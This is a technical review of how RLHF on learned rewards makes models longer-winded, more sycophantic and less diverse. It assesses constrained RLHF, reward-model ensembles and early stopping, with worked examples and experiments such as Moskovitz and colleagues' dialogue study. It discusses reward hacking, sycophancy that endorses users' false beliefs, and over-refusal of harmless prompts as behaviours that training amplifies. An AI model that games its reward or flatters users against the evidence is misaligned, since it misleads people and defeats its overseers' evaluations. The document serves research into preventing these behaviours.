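# Constrained RLHF, reward-model ensembles and early stopping: do they limit sycophancy, length growth and diversity loss?

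## Why unscored behaviour drifts when a model is trained on a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from those comparisons to score any response, and further training pushes the language model toward responses that score well. Developers use it for qualities that no simple program can check, such as whether an explanation is helpful.

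Training on a learned reward also changes behaviour that nobody set out to change. Answers tend to get longer, the model agrees more readily with users, even when they are wrong, and its answers to any one question become more alike. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes wordiness and sycophancy (endorsing or flattering a user's view against the evidence) among the surface traits that training amplifies because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. Researchers have tried three kinds of remedy: constraints that hold a measured quantity at a threshold, ensembles of reward models that lower the score where their members disagree, and rules that stop training early. What each remedy can achieve depends on how the drift arises.

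### From comparisons to a reward

The language model in training is the policy. For each prompt x it defines a probability distribution over responses y. The reference policy is the same model before this stage, usually after some supervised training on example answers. To collect data, developers sample two responses to a prompt and ask a labeller which is better. They then fit a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number r(x, y). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

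P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a two-point lead gives it 88%.

The formula does not represent the reason behind a preference. Suppose labellers choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 73% of the time. A well-fitted reward model then scores the longer answer one point higher, which is not an error. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert gives roughly this explanation for why answers grow longer: average users prefer long, complete answers because they read as more thorough and trustworthy. Preference data can favour agreement in the same way.

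### The objective and its optimum

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard training objective. The policy π should maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises drift from π_ref. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only reliable on responses like those the labellers saw.

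The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective shows why π* is the optimum. For each prompt, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy cannot change β log Z(x), and −β · KL(π ‖ π*) reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*.

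The ideal result of RLHF multiplies the probability of each response the reference policy could already produce by a factor that depends only on the response's score. Halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so 1/β is a natural measure of optimization pressure.

Training approaches this optimum in many small updates. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of responses that score better than a learned estimate of the expected score, and limits how far each update moves the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces that learned estimate with the average score of several responses to the same prompt. When a run stops short of the optimum, the number of training steps also determines how strongly the reward has shaped the policy.

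Best-of-n sampling optimises for the reward without training, by drawing n responses from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest reward. Researchers long computed its drift from that policy, measured as KL divergence, as log n − (n−1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that this formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. The true divergence stays below log 2, about 0.69 nats, for every n, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing. The formula is accurate when no response is likely enough to appear twice among the n samples, so it suits long free-form answers much better than yes-or-no questions.

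### The covariance identity

Now take any feature g(x, y) that is not part of the reward: the length of the response, say, or a 1 if it agrees with the user and a 0 if it does not. Fix a prompt and write t for the pressure 1/β. As t rises, the logarithm of each response's probability changes at the rate r(y) − E_t[r], where E_t is the average under the policy at pressure t. Responses that score above the current average gain probability and the others lose it. Averaging g with these changes gives

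d/dt E_t[g] = E_t[g · (r − E_t[r])] = Cov_t(g, r)

The mean of an unscored feature g therefore changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the current policy. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the identity in this form. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that the total change in the mean since the reference policy equals the covariance of g with exp(r/β) under the reference policy, divided by Z. They also prove a similar result for best-of-n, in which a power of the response's reward rank replaces the exponential.

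If g is the reward itself, the covariance is a variance and cannot be negative, so at the optimum the mean reward never falls as pressure rises. The KL divergence never falls either, because *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that its rate of change is t times the variance of the reward for any policy of this exponential form. An unscored feature can rise or fall, and can change direction as pressure increases. Under weak pressure, sycophancy on a prompt rises if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones, but Shapira and colleagues show that under strong pressure a few agreeing responses with extreme scores can reverse the direction of this change. A reassuring measurement early in a run is therefore weak evidence about how the model will behave at the end.

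The identity also holds when the reward is accurate. Thorough answers are often longer, so some of the growth in length may be worth having. The covariance between length and reward is the same whether the reward model favours length itself or something that tends to accompany it.

### A worked example

Suppose 20% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are long, and long responses score one point higher than short ones. The odds of a long response start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Training at pressure 1/β multiplies these odds by exp(1/β). At 1/β = 1, the odds become 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68, so about 40% of responses are long. At 1/β = 2, they become 0.25 × 7.39 = 1.85, so about 65% are long.

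| Pressure 1/β | Share of long responses | Rate of change (covariance) | KL divergence from reference, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.14 | 0.93 |

The covariance here is p(1 − p), where p is the current share of long responses, so the drift is fastest when long and short responses are equally common. It is slow where the reference policy almost never or almost always produces long responses. Best-of-n also shifts quickly towards long responses. If 20% of responses are long, the chance that at least one sample is long is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, with four samples and 97% with sixteen.

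The last column shows that the share of long responses more than triples for less than half a nat of divergence, which is small compared with the experiments below. This is possible because a KL limit bounds the policy's total movement, and all of that movement can go into changing one feature.

### Overoptimization and the gold-reward test

If optimization pressure moves every feature that covaries with the learned reward, it also moves true quality, usually upward at first. Overoptimization is the stage at which the learned reward still rises while true quality falls. Measuring overoptimization with human raters is expensive because each point on the quality curve needs many new judgments.

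Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human judgements by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a policy using only a proxy's reward, by PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

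The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. Where d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, with a and b as fitted constants. The best-of-n peak is therefore at d = a/(2b). The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Larger proxy models and more comparison data gave better gold scores.

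The covariance identity implies that, for a policy at the optimum, the gold score peaks when its covariance with the proxy score, measured over the current policy's responses, reaches zero. The proxy may still rank the original responses quite well at that point. Gao and colleagues add that independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy could not cause the later decline, because the gold score would then keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy score. The proxy must therefore fail systematically on high-scoring responses.

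In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. It made the runs settle earlier, much as early stopping would, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so KL divergence can't be used to compare optimization pressure between the two methods.

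*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. By that rule, ten times as many comparisons raise the useful KL budget by only about 2.3 nats.

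Much later work on ensembles and constraints used the gold-reward test as a template, but the test can miss side effects because the gold score is a single number from another learned model. If that model overrates long answers, length growth counts as improvement. Correcting for length does not necessarily restore true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. In its experiments, a length correction did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

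### Measuring length, sycophancy and diversity

A side-effect metric tracks behaviour that the reward does not explicitly include. Length, for example, is easy to measure as the average number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per response on a fixed set of prompts.

Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy as the average rate at which the policy's responses endorse a false belief that the user states or implies in the prompt. A person or another model has to judge what counts as endorsement. The definition excludes flattery, such as excessive praise for a weak poem, which other researchers include.

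Diversity is how much the responses to one prompt differ from each other. Researchers often measure it by dividing the number of distinct word pairs across several responses by the total number of word pairs. This ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, so longer responses can seem less diverse even when they aren't, unless the experimenter compares samples of equal length.

Diversity also fits the identity less directly, because it is a property of the whole distribution rather than of any single response. A standard measure is entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly. Entropy falls as pressure increases if the responses that are already likely also score well. Otherwise it can rise for a while. In the worked example, the mix of long and short responses becomes more even until it reaches half and half, at 1/β of about 1.4, then becomes uneven in the other direction.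 At very high pressure, the model produces only the top-scoring responses. Rafailov and colleagues give preserving diversity as one purpose of the KL term, but that is not evidence of how much diversity the term preserves.

### Where each remedy acts

A constraint changes the reward weights or caps a quantity. In the simplest case, training subtracts λ·g from the reward, where g is the feature and the weight λ increases while g exceeds its threshold. The drift in g then becomes Cov(g, r) − λ·Var(g), which is zero in the worked example when λ is one point per long response. Some constraints cap a component of the reward at a proxy point, the value above which further increases lower evaluated quality.

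The penalty also changes the drift of any other feature h, which becomes Cov(h, r) − λ·Cov(h, g). If confident wording is more common in short answers, a penalty on length adds pressure toward confident wording. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed an outcome of this kind when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by GRPO with a penalty per token. Responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change.

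An ensemble replaces the reward r with a combined score, but the optimal policy keeps the same form. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF (2026)* derives one rule for combining rewards, which averages exp(r/β) over the plausible rewards. The resulting effective score is at or above their mean, so this rule favours uncertain responses. Ensembles meant to prevent overoptimization instead lower the scores of such responses. In either case, length drifts according to its covariance with the combined score. If every ensemble member gives long answers the same bonus, penalizing disagreement leaves that drift unchanged.

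Early stopping limits the amount of optimization without changing the reward. In the example, a run that stops at 1/β = 1 has 40% long responses, which is still double the original share, compared with 65% for a run that continues to 1/β = 2.

All of these covariances are computed over responses from the current policy, which much of the published evidence does not account for. A reward model's scores can be unrelated to length on a fixed benchmark but related to it on the responses that training makes common. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a fixed set can distinguish a bias that is gone from one that has moved elsewhere. Of the 30 published works on reducing reward biases that they examined, none reported the evidence needed to tell. Showing that a method limits a side effect therefore requires measuring that side effect on the trained policy.

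## Constrained RLHF with proxy points: the dialogue experiment of Moskovitz and colleagues

Developers often build a reward from several components, such as one score for helpfulness and another for safety, and train on a weighted sum. Each component can stop tracking quality at a different point in the run, in which case no single stopping time suits all of them. The weights are also hard to choose because the best ones depend on how long the run will last.

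Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, proposed giving each component of the reward its own limit. They first located each component's proxy point, where further increases start to lower evaluated quality. They then trained a model under constraints meant to hold each component at that point.

### The task and the evaluation score

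The task used DailyDialog, a dataset of transcripts of conversations between people. The model, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, read a snippet of up to five utterances and wrote the next one. The dataset had about 35,000 utterances for training and 3,000 each for validation and testing.

The reward had two components, METEOR and an intent score. METEOR measures how closely the model's utterance matches what the person in the transcript said next, based on words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both utterances in the same category, such as "inform" or "question", and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of responses whose intent matches.

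The experiment tests what happens when a model optimizes two imperfect scores. METEOR is a fixed formula, and the intent classifier learned to categorize utterances, not to predict which responses people prefer, so neither is a reward model in the sense of the previous section. Despite the paper's title, the experiment involves no human feedback.

In place of human ratings, the researchers averaged six automatic measures. Three of them (BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE-2) count how much wording the response shares with the transcript. The other three stand for diversity: the number of distinct three-word sequences in the output, the number of such sequences that occur only once, and the length of the longest response. After rescaling each measure to run from 0 to 1, they computed

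evaluation score = ½ · (mean of the three overlap measures + mean of the three diversity measures)

Moskovitz and colleagues chose their measures to produce a score that would first rise and then fall as either reward increased, and they state that they were not trying to model human preferences. Overoptimization was therefore part of the design, so the experiment can test whether constraints keep a policy near a known turning point, but it provides little evidence of how often such turning points occur in practice.

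The score also rewards length. The length of the longest response makes up a sixth of the weight, and counts of three-word sequences tend to rise when the model writes more. A method could therefore score higher just by making responses longer, and the researchers did not report average length separately.

Diversity makes up half of the score, but the main results give only the combined score. An appendix plots another diversity measure, the unpredictability of each word given the two before it. All five methods score between about 1.8 and 2.0, and the paper draws no conclusion from the plot.

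### Finding the proxy points

To find the turning points, the researchers trained GPT-2 with PPO on one component at a time, without a KL penalty and with five random seeds each. They measured both components and the evaluation score throughout each run. The evaluation score rose and then fell in both sets of runs. It followed the same pattern when plotted against KL divergence, which stayed below 2 nats, far less than in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments.

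The two turning points are poor joint limits if the components are correlated. By the covariance identity, optimizing METEOR alone then also changes the intent score, so the METEOR value at which quality peaks depends on the accompanying intent score. When training optimizes both components, the same METEOR value comes with a different intent score.

A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Let m and i be the two components, both starting at 0, and let true quality be −(m − 1)² − (i − 1)², which is highest at m = 1, i = 1. Suppose a run on m alone also raises i by half as much, so that i = 0.5m. Quality along that run is −(m − 1)² − (0.5m − 1)², which peaks at m = 1.2, because pushing m past 1 also brings i closer to its best value. If i instead falls by half as much as m rises, the peak is at m = 0.4. If i does not move, the peak is at the correct value, m = 1.

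Moskovitz and colleagues dealt with this by pooling the measurements from all ten runs. They fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both components together, excluded the regions with little data, and took the highest remaining point. This point had an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23, which differed from the turning points found for each component separately.

This joint proxy point is a prediction, because none of the ten runs had reached it. The fitted surface was a polynomial of degree 10, which in two variables can have 66 coefficients. The runs supplied only 200 measurements, 20 each, and many came from neighbouring moments of the same run. A fit that flexible could easily put its peak in the wrong place.

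Two checks support it. In the conference version of *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) refitted the surface with 10 and then 5 measurements per run, and its peak stayed in the same region. They also trained one policy toward the joint point and another toward the two separately estimated points, and the first policy got the better evaluation score. The second check is more convincing because it tests trained policies instead of the fit.

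### The constrained problem and its multipliers

Constrained training maximizes one quantity while holding others to thresholds:

maximize v₀(π) subject to vᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for each component i

Here vᵢ(π) is the average reward that policy π earns on component i, and θᵢ is the threshold. Ordinary training methods need a single objective, so the researchers used Lagrangian relaxation, which moves the constraints into the objective:

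L(π, μ) = v₀(π) + Σᵢ μᵢ · (vᵢ(π) − θᵢ), with every μᵢ ≥ 0

Each μᵢ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on one component. Training adjusts the policy to raise L and the multipliers to lower it. With step size η, the multiplier update is

μᵢ ← max(0, μᵢ − η · (vᵢ − θᵢ))

When the constraint is a floor, a component's multiplier grows while the component is below its threshold, and the policy receives more reward for improving it. Once the component is above the threshold, the multiplier shrinks until it reaches zero. For a ceiling, the signs reverse, which gives the growing penalty described in the previous section. For an exact target, the multiplier may be positive or negative.

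In this example, the intent threshold is 0.48, the step size is 1, and the multipliers for the floor and the exact target both start at 0.10. The table shows the results of applying the three rules to the same series of intent scores. Each entry is the weight the constraint places on intent after the update.

| Update | Measured intent | Floor | Exact target | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
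| 2 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.16 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.28 |

Intent passes its threshold at the third update, but both the floor and the exact target keep rewarding it through the fifth. A multiplier adds up past violations, so it changes late and the component overshoots. From the sixth update, the exact target starts to penalize intent, while the floor's weight stays at zero however high intent climbs.

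The effect of the multipliers also depends on the main objective v₀. In their two most successful methods, Moskovitz and colleagues set v₀ to the negative KL divergence from the reference policy. The goal is then to meet the thresholds while staying as close to the reference policy as possible. Apart from a constant, the Lagrangian becomes Σᵢ μᵢvᵢ − KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is the standard RLHF objective with β = 1 and the weighted sum as its reward.

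Each multiplier is thus the optimization pressure (1/β) on its own component. The method increases the pressure until the component reaches its threshold. With only one component, the solution is the policy that an ordinary KL penalty would give with the right β, so the constraint only replaces a search for β. With two or more components, the constraints also set the balance between them.

The working version differs from these formulas in a few ways. The researchers squashed the multipliers into the range 0 to 1 for floors and −1 to 1 for exact targets, because unbounded multipliers made training unstable. They weighted the KL term by 2 minus the sum of the two multipliers. They used little momentum in the multiplier updates, since momentum kept the weights high after a component had reached its threshold. They also measured violations from the rewards that responses actually received, because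 the model's estimates were inaccurate early in training.

### Floors, ceilings and exact targets

The experiment compared five methods:

| Method | Main objective | Limit on METEOR and intent |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximize a fixed weighted sum of the two | None |
| PPO-SAT | Minimize squared distance from both proxy points, with fixed weights | Soft target, without multipliers |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the reference policy | Floor |
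| All-PPO | Maximize a fixed weighted sum of the two | Ceiling |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the reference policy | Exact target |

Ordinary PPO was also constrained, because its KL coefficient rose when divergence exceeded a target of 0.5 and fell when divergence was lower, as a Lagrange multiplier would. The experiment therefore compares limiting the policy's total divergence with limiting each component of the reward.

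PPO-SAT applies its squared penalty to each response separately, but the intent score of a single response can only be 0 or 1. With a target of 0.48, a response with the right intent gets a penalty of 0.52², or about 0.27, while one with the wrong intent gets 0.48², or about 0.23. The intent term therefore slightly favours responses that miss the intent, and it does not steer the average toward 0.48. A constraint on the average avoids this problem.

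The floor in μ-PPO has a different weakness. Suppose intent has reached 0.48 but METEOR is still below 0.23. Training continues to push METEOR up, and if the two components covary, intent rises too. The intent multiplier cannot fall below zero, so only the KL term limits this rise. The squashed multiplier is weaker still, because it approaches zero without reaching it, so intent continues to add a little to the reward. In the experiment, μ-PPO did push intent past its proxy point. An exact target can counter this by giving intent a negative weight.

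All-PPO kept both component scores below their ceilings, but its objective maximizes the same scores that its constraints limit. The multipliers swung widely as the run alternated between raising the scores and holding them down.

### Results

Each method ran for 128,000 steps with five seeds. ξ-PPO finished with the highest evaluation score, slightly ahead of μ-PPO, and both beat PPO, PPO-SAT and All-PPO. The researchers suggest that μ-PPO may have finished second because intent drifted past its proxy point. The evaluation curves for all five methods lie between about 0.58 and 0.70, so the gains were modest.

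The comparison was fair in its use of computing, because the researchers gave PPO and PPO-SAT ten runs each to find their best fixed weights, the same number they had used to find the proxy points. However, they chose the proxy points to maximize the same evaluation score they then used to rank the methods. They chose PPO's weights the same way, so the ranking stands, but no independent measure confirms that the responses improved.

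Individual responses give some reason for doubt. In one test conversation, a patient describes a sore throat and a headache. A PPO-SAT reply that asks for the patient's name and then repeats the word "Moth" scored 0.60. A ξ-PPO reply that sensibly asks about fever scored 0.70, a gap nearly as wide as the whole range of the training curves. In another, a university has just turned down a student. ξ-PPO's reply, "What did you do?", scored 0.65, while PPO-SAT's reply, which asked whether something had happened, scored 0.62.

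The researchers next set both thresholds 10% lower, and then 10% higher. With the lower thresholds, about 0.43 for intent and 0.21 for METEOR, the evaluation score rose faster at first but leveled off at a lower value. The policy reached these targets early and spent the rest of the run moving back toward the reference policy. The higher thresholds, about 0.53 and 0.25, pushed both components past the point where they were useful and lowered the score.

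High thresholds do harm because of how the formula weights the KL term. If the policy cannot reach a threshold, the multiplier for that threshold rises to its upper limit of 1. When both multipliers are at 1, the KL term has a weight of 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and nothing keeps the policy near the reference. Setting a threshold too low only gives up some quality, so a developer who is unsure where the proxy point lies is safer choosing a lower value.

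Moskovitz and colleagues also trained for three times as long to test whether the constraint could replace a well-chosen stopping time. Across three seeds, ξ-PPO held its evaluation score better than PPO, whose fixed weights suited the original run length. But one of the three ξ-PPO runs became unstable after about twice the normal length, with its METEOR score falling below the threshold and its evaluation score dropping too. One failure in three is too many for a method meant to make long runs safe, though three seeds are too few to establish the true failure rate.

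The last experiment searched for the proxy points within a single run, using Nelder-Mead, a search method that needs no gradients. With two thresholds, the method keeps three candidate pairs. It trains the policy toward each pair with ξ-PPO, measures the evaluation score, and replaces the worst pair with a point on the opposite side of the other two. The whole search took 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million for the original procedure's ten exploratory runs and final run. It still gave strong evaluation scores, although in one of the runs shown it settled on a local peak of the fitted surface instead of the highest one.

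Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of workable thresholds was small, so the first few candidates may already have included a decent pair. They started the search near the untrained model's scores because random starting points produced thresholds that the policy could not reach. In the 2024 version they added BLEU as a third reward component, and the search again beat PPO with a third of the training steps. BLEU is also one of the six measures in their evaluation score, so the policy was rewarded directly for part of that score.

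All of these methods need the true evaluation, either to locate the proxy points beforehand or to guide the search. In this experiment, that evaluation was a formula that took little compute. In a real system, a team would have to pause training to collect human ratings or a substitute for them. The team could also use those ratings to decide when to stop an ordinary run, so the case for constraints depends on whether they handle several components better than a single stopping time does.

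### Whether the multipliers settle

The unstable run points to a general problem with training a policy and its multipliers together. In an idealized setting where training can directly adjust the policy's whole distribution of behaviour, theory guarantees that the average over all iterations approaches the solution, but the policy at any one iteration may keep circling it. A developer releases the final policy, and would have to draw at random from the policies of all iterations to get the average behaviour. Even the guarantee about the average is uncertain for neural networks, because the idealized setting doesn't apply to them.

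Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate the circling with a small problem. In its simplest form, one player chooses x to maximize the product x·y while the other chooses y to minimize it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both move at once with step size α, the updates are

x ← x + αy and y ← y − αx

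Each round multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), which is always more than 1. With α = 0.1, the pair spirals outward, and its distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per round and is 12 times as large after 500 rounds. Constrained RLHF has a similar structure because the Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers. The KL penalty stabilizes the policy, but no similar term stabilizes the multipliers.

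Their remedy is an optimistic update. In each round, the policy and the multipliers first take a provisional step based on each other's previous values. They then take the real step from the same starting point, using each other's provisional values. The circling dies down because each update accounts for the other's expected move. Li and colleagues prove that the final policy then converges to the optimum if training can adjust the response distribution directly. For a neural network, they prove that the final policy comes within a distance of the optimum that depends on estimation error and on how well the network can represent the optimal policy.

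The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. That is impossible when a score must equal an exact target, so the theorem as stated covers lower and upper bounds but not the equality constraints of ξ-PPO, which did best in the dialogue experiment. The theorem also concerns only the learned scores in the constraints, so better convergence would not help control length, sycophancy or diversity unless one of those scores measured them.

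### Judges as constraints

An average can meet its threshold while many individual responses fail badly. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta, 2024) introduced constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO), which instead checks each response against a requirement. The judges that do this are simple programs or language models. Training then favours responses that pass and earn a high reward, and discourages those that fail. The method needs no multipliers, so it avoids their oscillations.

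CGPO had five judges, which checked for unnecessary refusals, precise instruction following, correct mathematics and code, factual accuracy, and safety. It beat ordinary PPO on benchmarks for chat, reasoning and coding, and it prevented the severe reward hacking that PPO developed on coding tasks. Because a judge checks a requirement directly, researchers don't have to find a proxy point. None of the five judges targeted general length growth, sycophancy or loss of diversity. A factuality judge could catch a response that endorses a user's false claim, but not excessive praise, and a judge that sees one response at a time cannot measure diversity.

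### A test with learned reward models

The dialogue experiment did not show whether a threshold works on a reward model trained on comparisons. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, included ξ-PPO as a baseline in a gold-reward test. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to relabel 30,000 comparisons. They then trained proxy models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those labels, and optimized a 7-billion-parameter policy against each.

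To set the threshold, they ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, noted the proxy score at which the gold score began to fall in each run, and used the most cautious of these values. The constraint kept the proxy score near the threshold, but the gold score kept changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that a proxy score alone may not show when overoptimization begins.

The mathematics above helps explain this. Many policies share the same average proxy score, and their true quality can differ widely. Only one of them has the lowest KL divergence, and a run that had converged to it would also have a steady gold score. The gold score kept changing, which suggests that the runs kept moving among policies with similar proxy scores. The threshold came from runs that had reached that proxy score by a different route, so it did not guarantee the quality of policies found by the new route.

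The same experiments show that a proxy score becomes less reliable as a policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Dai and colleagues compared the proxy's preferences with the gold model's in three repeated PPO runs. The two agreed on 72% to 76% of pairs when responses contained only words that were plausible given the reward model's training data, but on only 58% to 62% when responses contained implausible words. The share of responses with implausible words grew during training, and a threshold fixed at the start does not allow for the resulting decline in agreement.

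Dai and colleagues also tracked response length. PPO without a KL penalty approached the limit of 512 tokens, while PPO with a KL penalty produced shorter responses. The constrained method held the reward at a fixed value, but its response lengths were the least stable of all and varied unpredictably during training.

Dai and colleagues were presenting a rival method that penalizes the implausible words directly, so this was not a neutral trial. They also replaced the smooth bound on the multiplier with a hard cut-off at −1 and 1, because the original reacted too slowly in their shorter runs. They used only one reward model, so the constraint could not balance components against each other, which is where it is most useful. Even so, the unstable length is a reason to doubt that a limit on reward will also contain side effects.

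### A ceiling on the part of the reward that causes hacking

A proxy point assumes that a component is useful up to some value and harmful beyond it. Another option is to split the reward into a part worth maximizing and a part worth suppressing. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this after training. They train a new reward model to distinguish a model's responses before RLHF from its responses afterwards. They then break this reward into separate contributions using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a small number of active features.

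To find the harmful features, they collect examples of responses that earned a high reward by exploiting it. A feature counts as problematic if it raises the reward on these examples and contributes at least two standard deviations more than usual. For length, they found 22 such features, which covered wordy elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists. The contributions of the problematic features add up to R_hack and the rest to R_clean. One of their four repair methods then solves

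maximize E[R_clean] subject to E[R_hack] ≤ ε

They typically set ε at 10% to 20% of the original model's average R_hack. The multiplier follows the ceiling rule described earlier. The main objective leaves out the capped features, so this method, unlike All-PPO, does not maximize the score it limits.

The table shows results for the ceiling and three alternatives, including one that subtracts R_hack with a fixed weight. Each column comes from a separate test.

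| Method | Gold reward | Rate of responses both longer and worse | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the proxy reward | 3.52 | 0.42 | 23.4% |
| PPO with a length penalty | 3.85 | 0.32 | 16.8% |
| Fixed penalty on R_hack | 4.38 | 0.16 | 8.2% |
| Ceiling on R_hack | 4.35 | 0.15 | 8.8% |

The ceiling cut the rate of responses that were both longer and worse by almost two-thirds, and the model refused slightly more of the harmful prompts (90.9% against 89.8%). This result is much better evidence about length than the dialogue experiment, because it separates padding from useful detail. But the fixed penalty did about as well. Most of the benefit seems to come from identifying the right features, and the adaptive multiplier mainly removes the need to choose a penalty weight.

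Beigi and colleagues estimate that the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of reward hacking, so it can't protect against a kind that nobody has anticipated. They name sycophancy as a familiar form of reward hacking, but their repair experiments cover only synthetic overoptimization, length and excessive refusals. Using the method to cap sycophancy would first require labelled examples of it. Like CGPO's judges, the method scores one response at a time, so it has no obvious way to limit diversity loss.

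## Reward-model ensembles in a simulated test: Coste and colleagues

Unlike a constraint, an ensemble doesn't require developers to know in advance what to measure. They train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that a score may be wrong, whatever the cause. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used the gold-reward test, in which a large reward model replaces people both in labelling the data and in judging the final results.

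### Three ways to combine scores

Let R₁, …, R_k be the scores that k reward models give the same response, and let R̄ be their average. Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning them into one reward:

- Mean: R̄
- Worst case: the lowest of the k scores
- Variance penalty: R̄ − λ · (1/k) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)²

The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty for disagreement. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty are conservative, meaning that they lower the reward where ensemble members disagree.

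Suppose five reward models score three answers to a question. One answer is sound and has a true quality of 1.0, while the other two are padded and have a true quality of 0.5 each. One of the models badly overrates the first padded answer, and all five overrate the second.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
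| Padded, one member overrates it | 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Padded, all five overrate it | 2.9, 3.1, 3.0, 3.2, 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

When one member is wrong, the mean still ranks the padded answer above the sound one, while both conservative rules put the sound answer well ahead. When all five are wrong, every rule scores the padded answer about two points higher. The variance penalty can't correct this, because the five scores agree as closely on the padded answer as on the sound one.

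The variance penalty also lets small individual errors raise the reward. If four members agree exactly and the fifth overrates an answer by e, the mean rises by e/5 and the variance is 4e²/25, so the combined score changes by 0.2e − 0.16λe². With λ = 0.5, an overestimate below 2.5 points raises the reward, but never by more than 0.125. Under the mean rule, the gain has no upper limit. Under the worst-case rule, the gain is zero, but one member underrating a good answer by e lowers its score by the full e.

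Coste and colleagues argue that the worst-case rule prevents overoptimization as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. This is slightly too strong, because the condition only ensures that the combined score never exceeds the true reward. The true reward can still fall toward that score if the policy replaces a good answer that some member underrates with a worse one that all members rate correctly.

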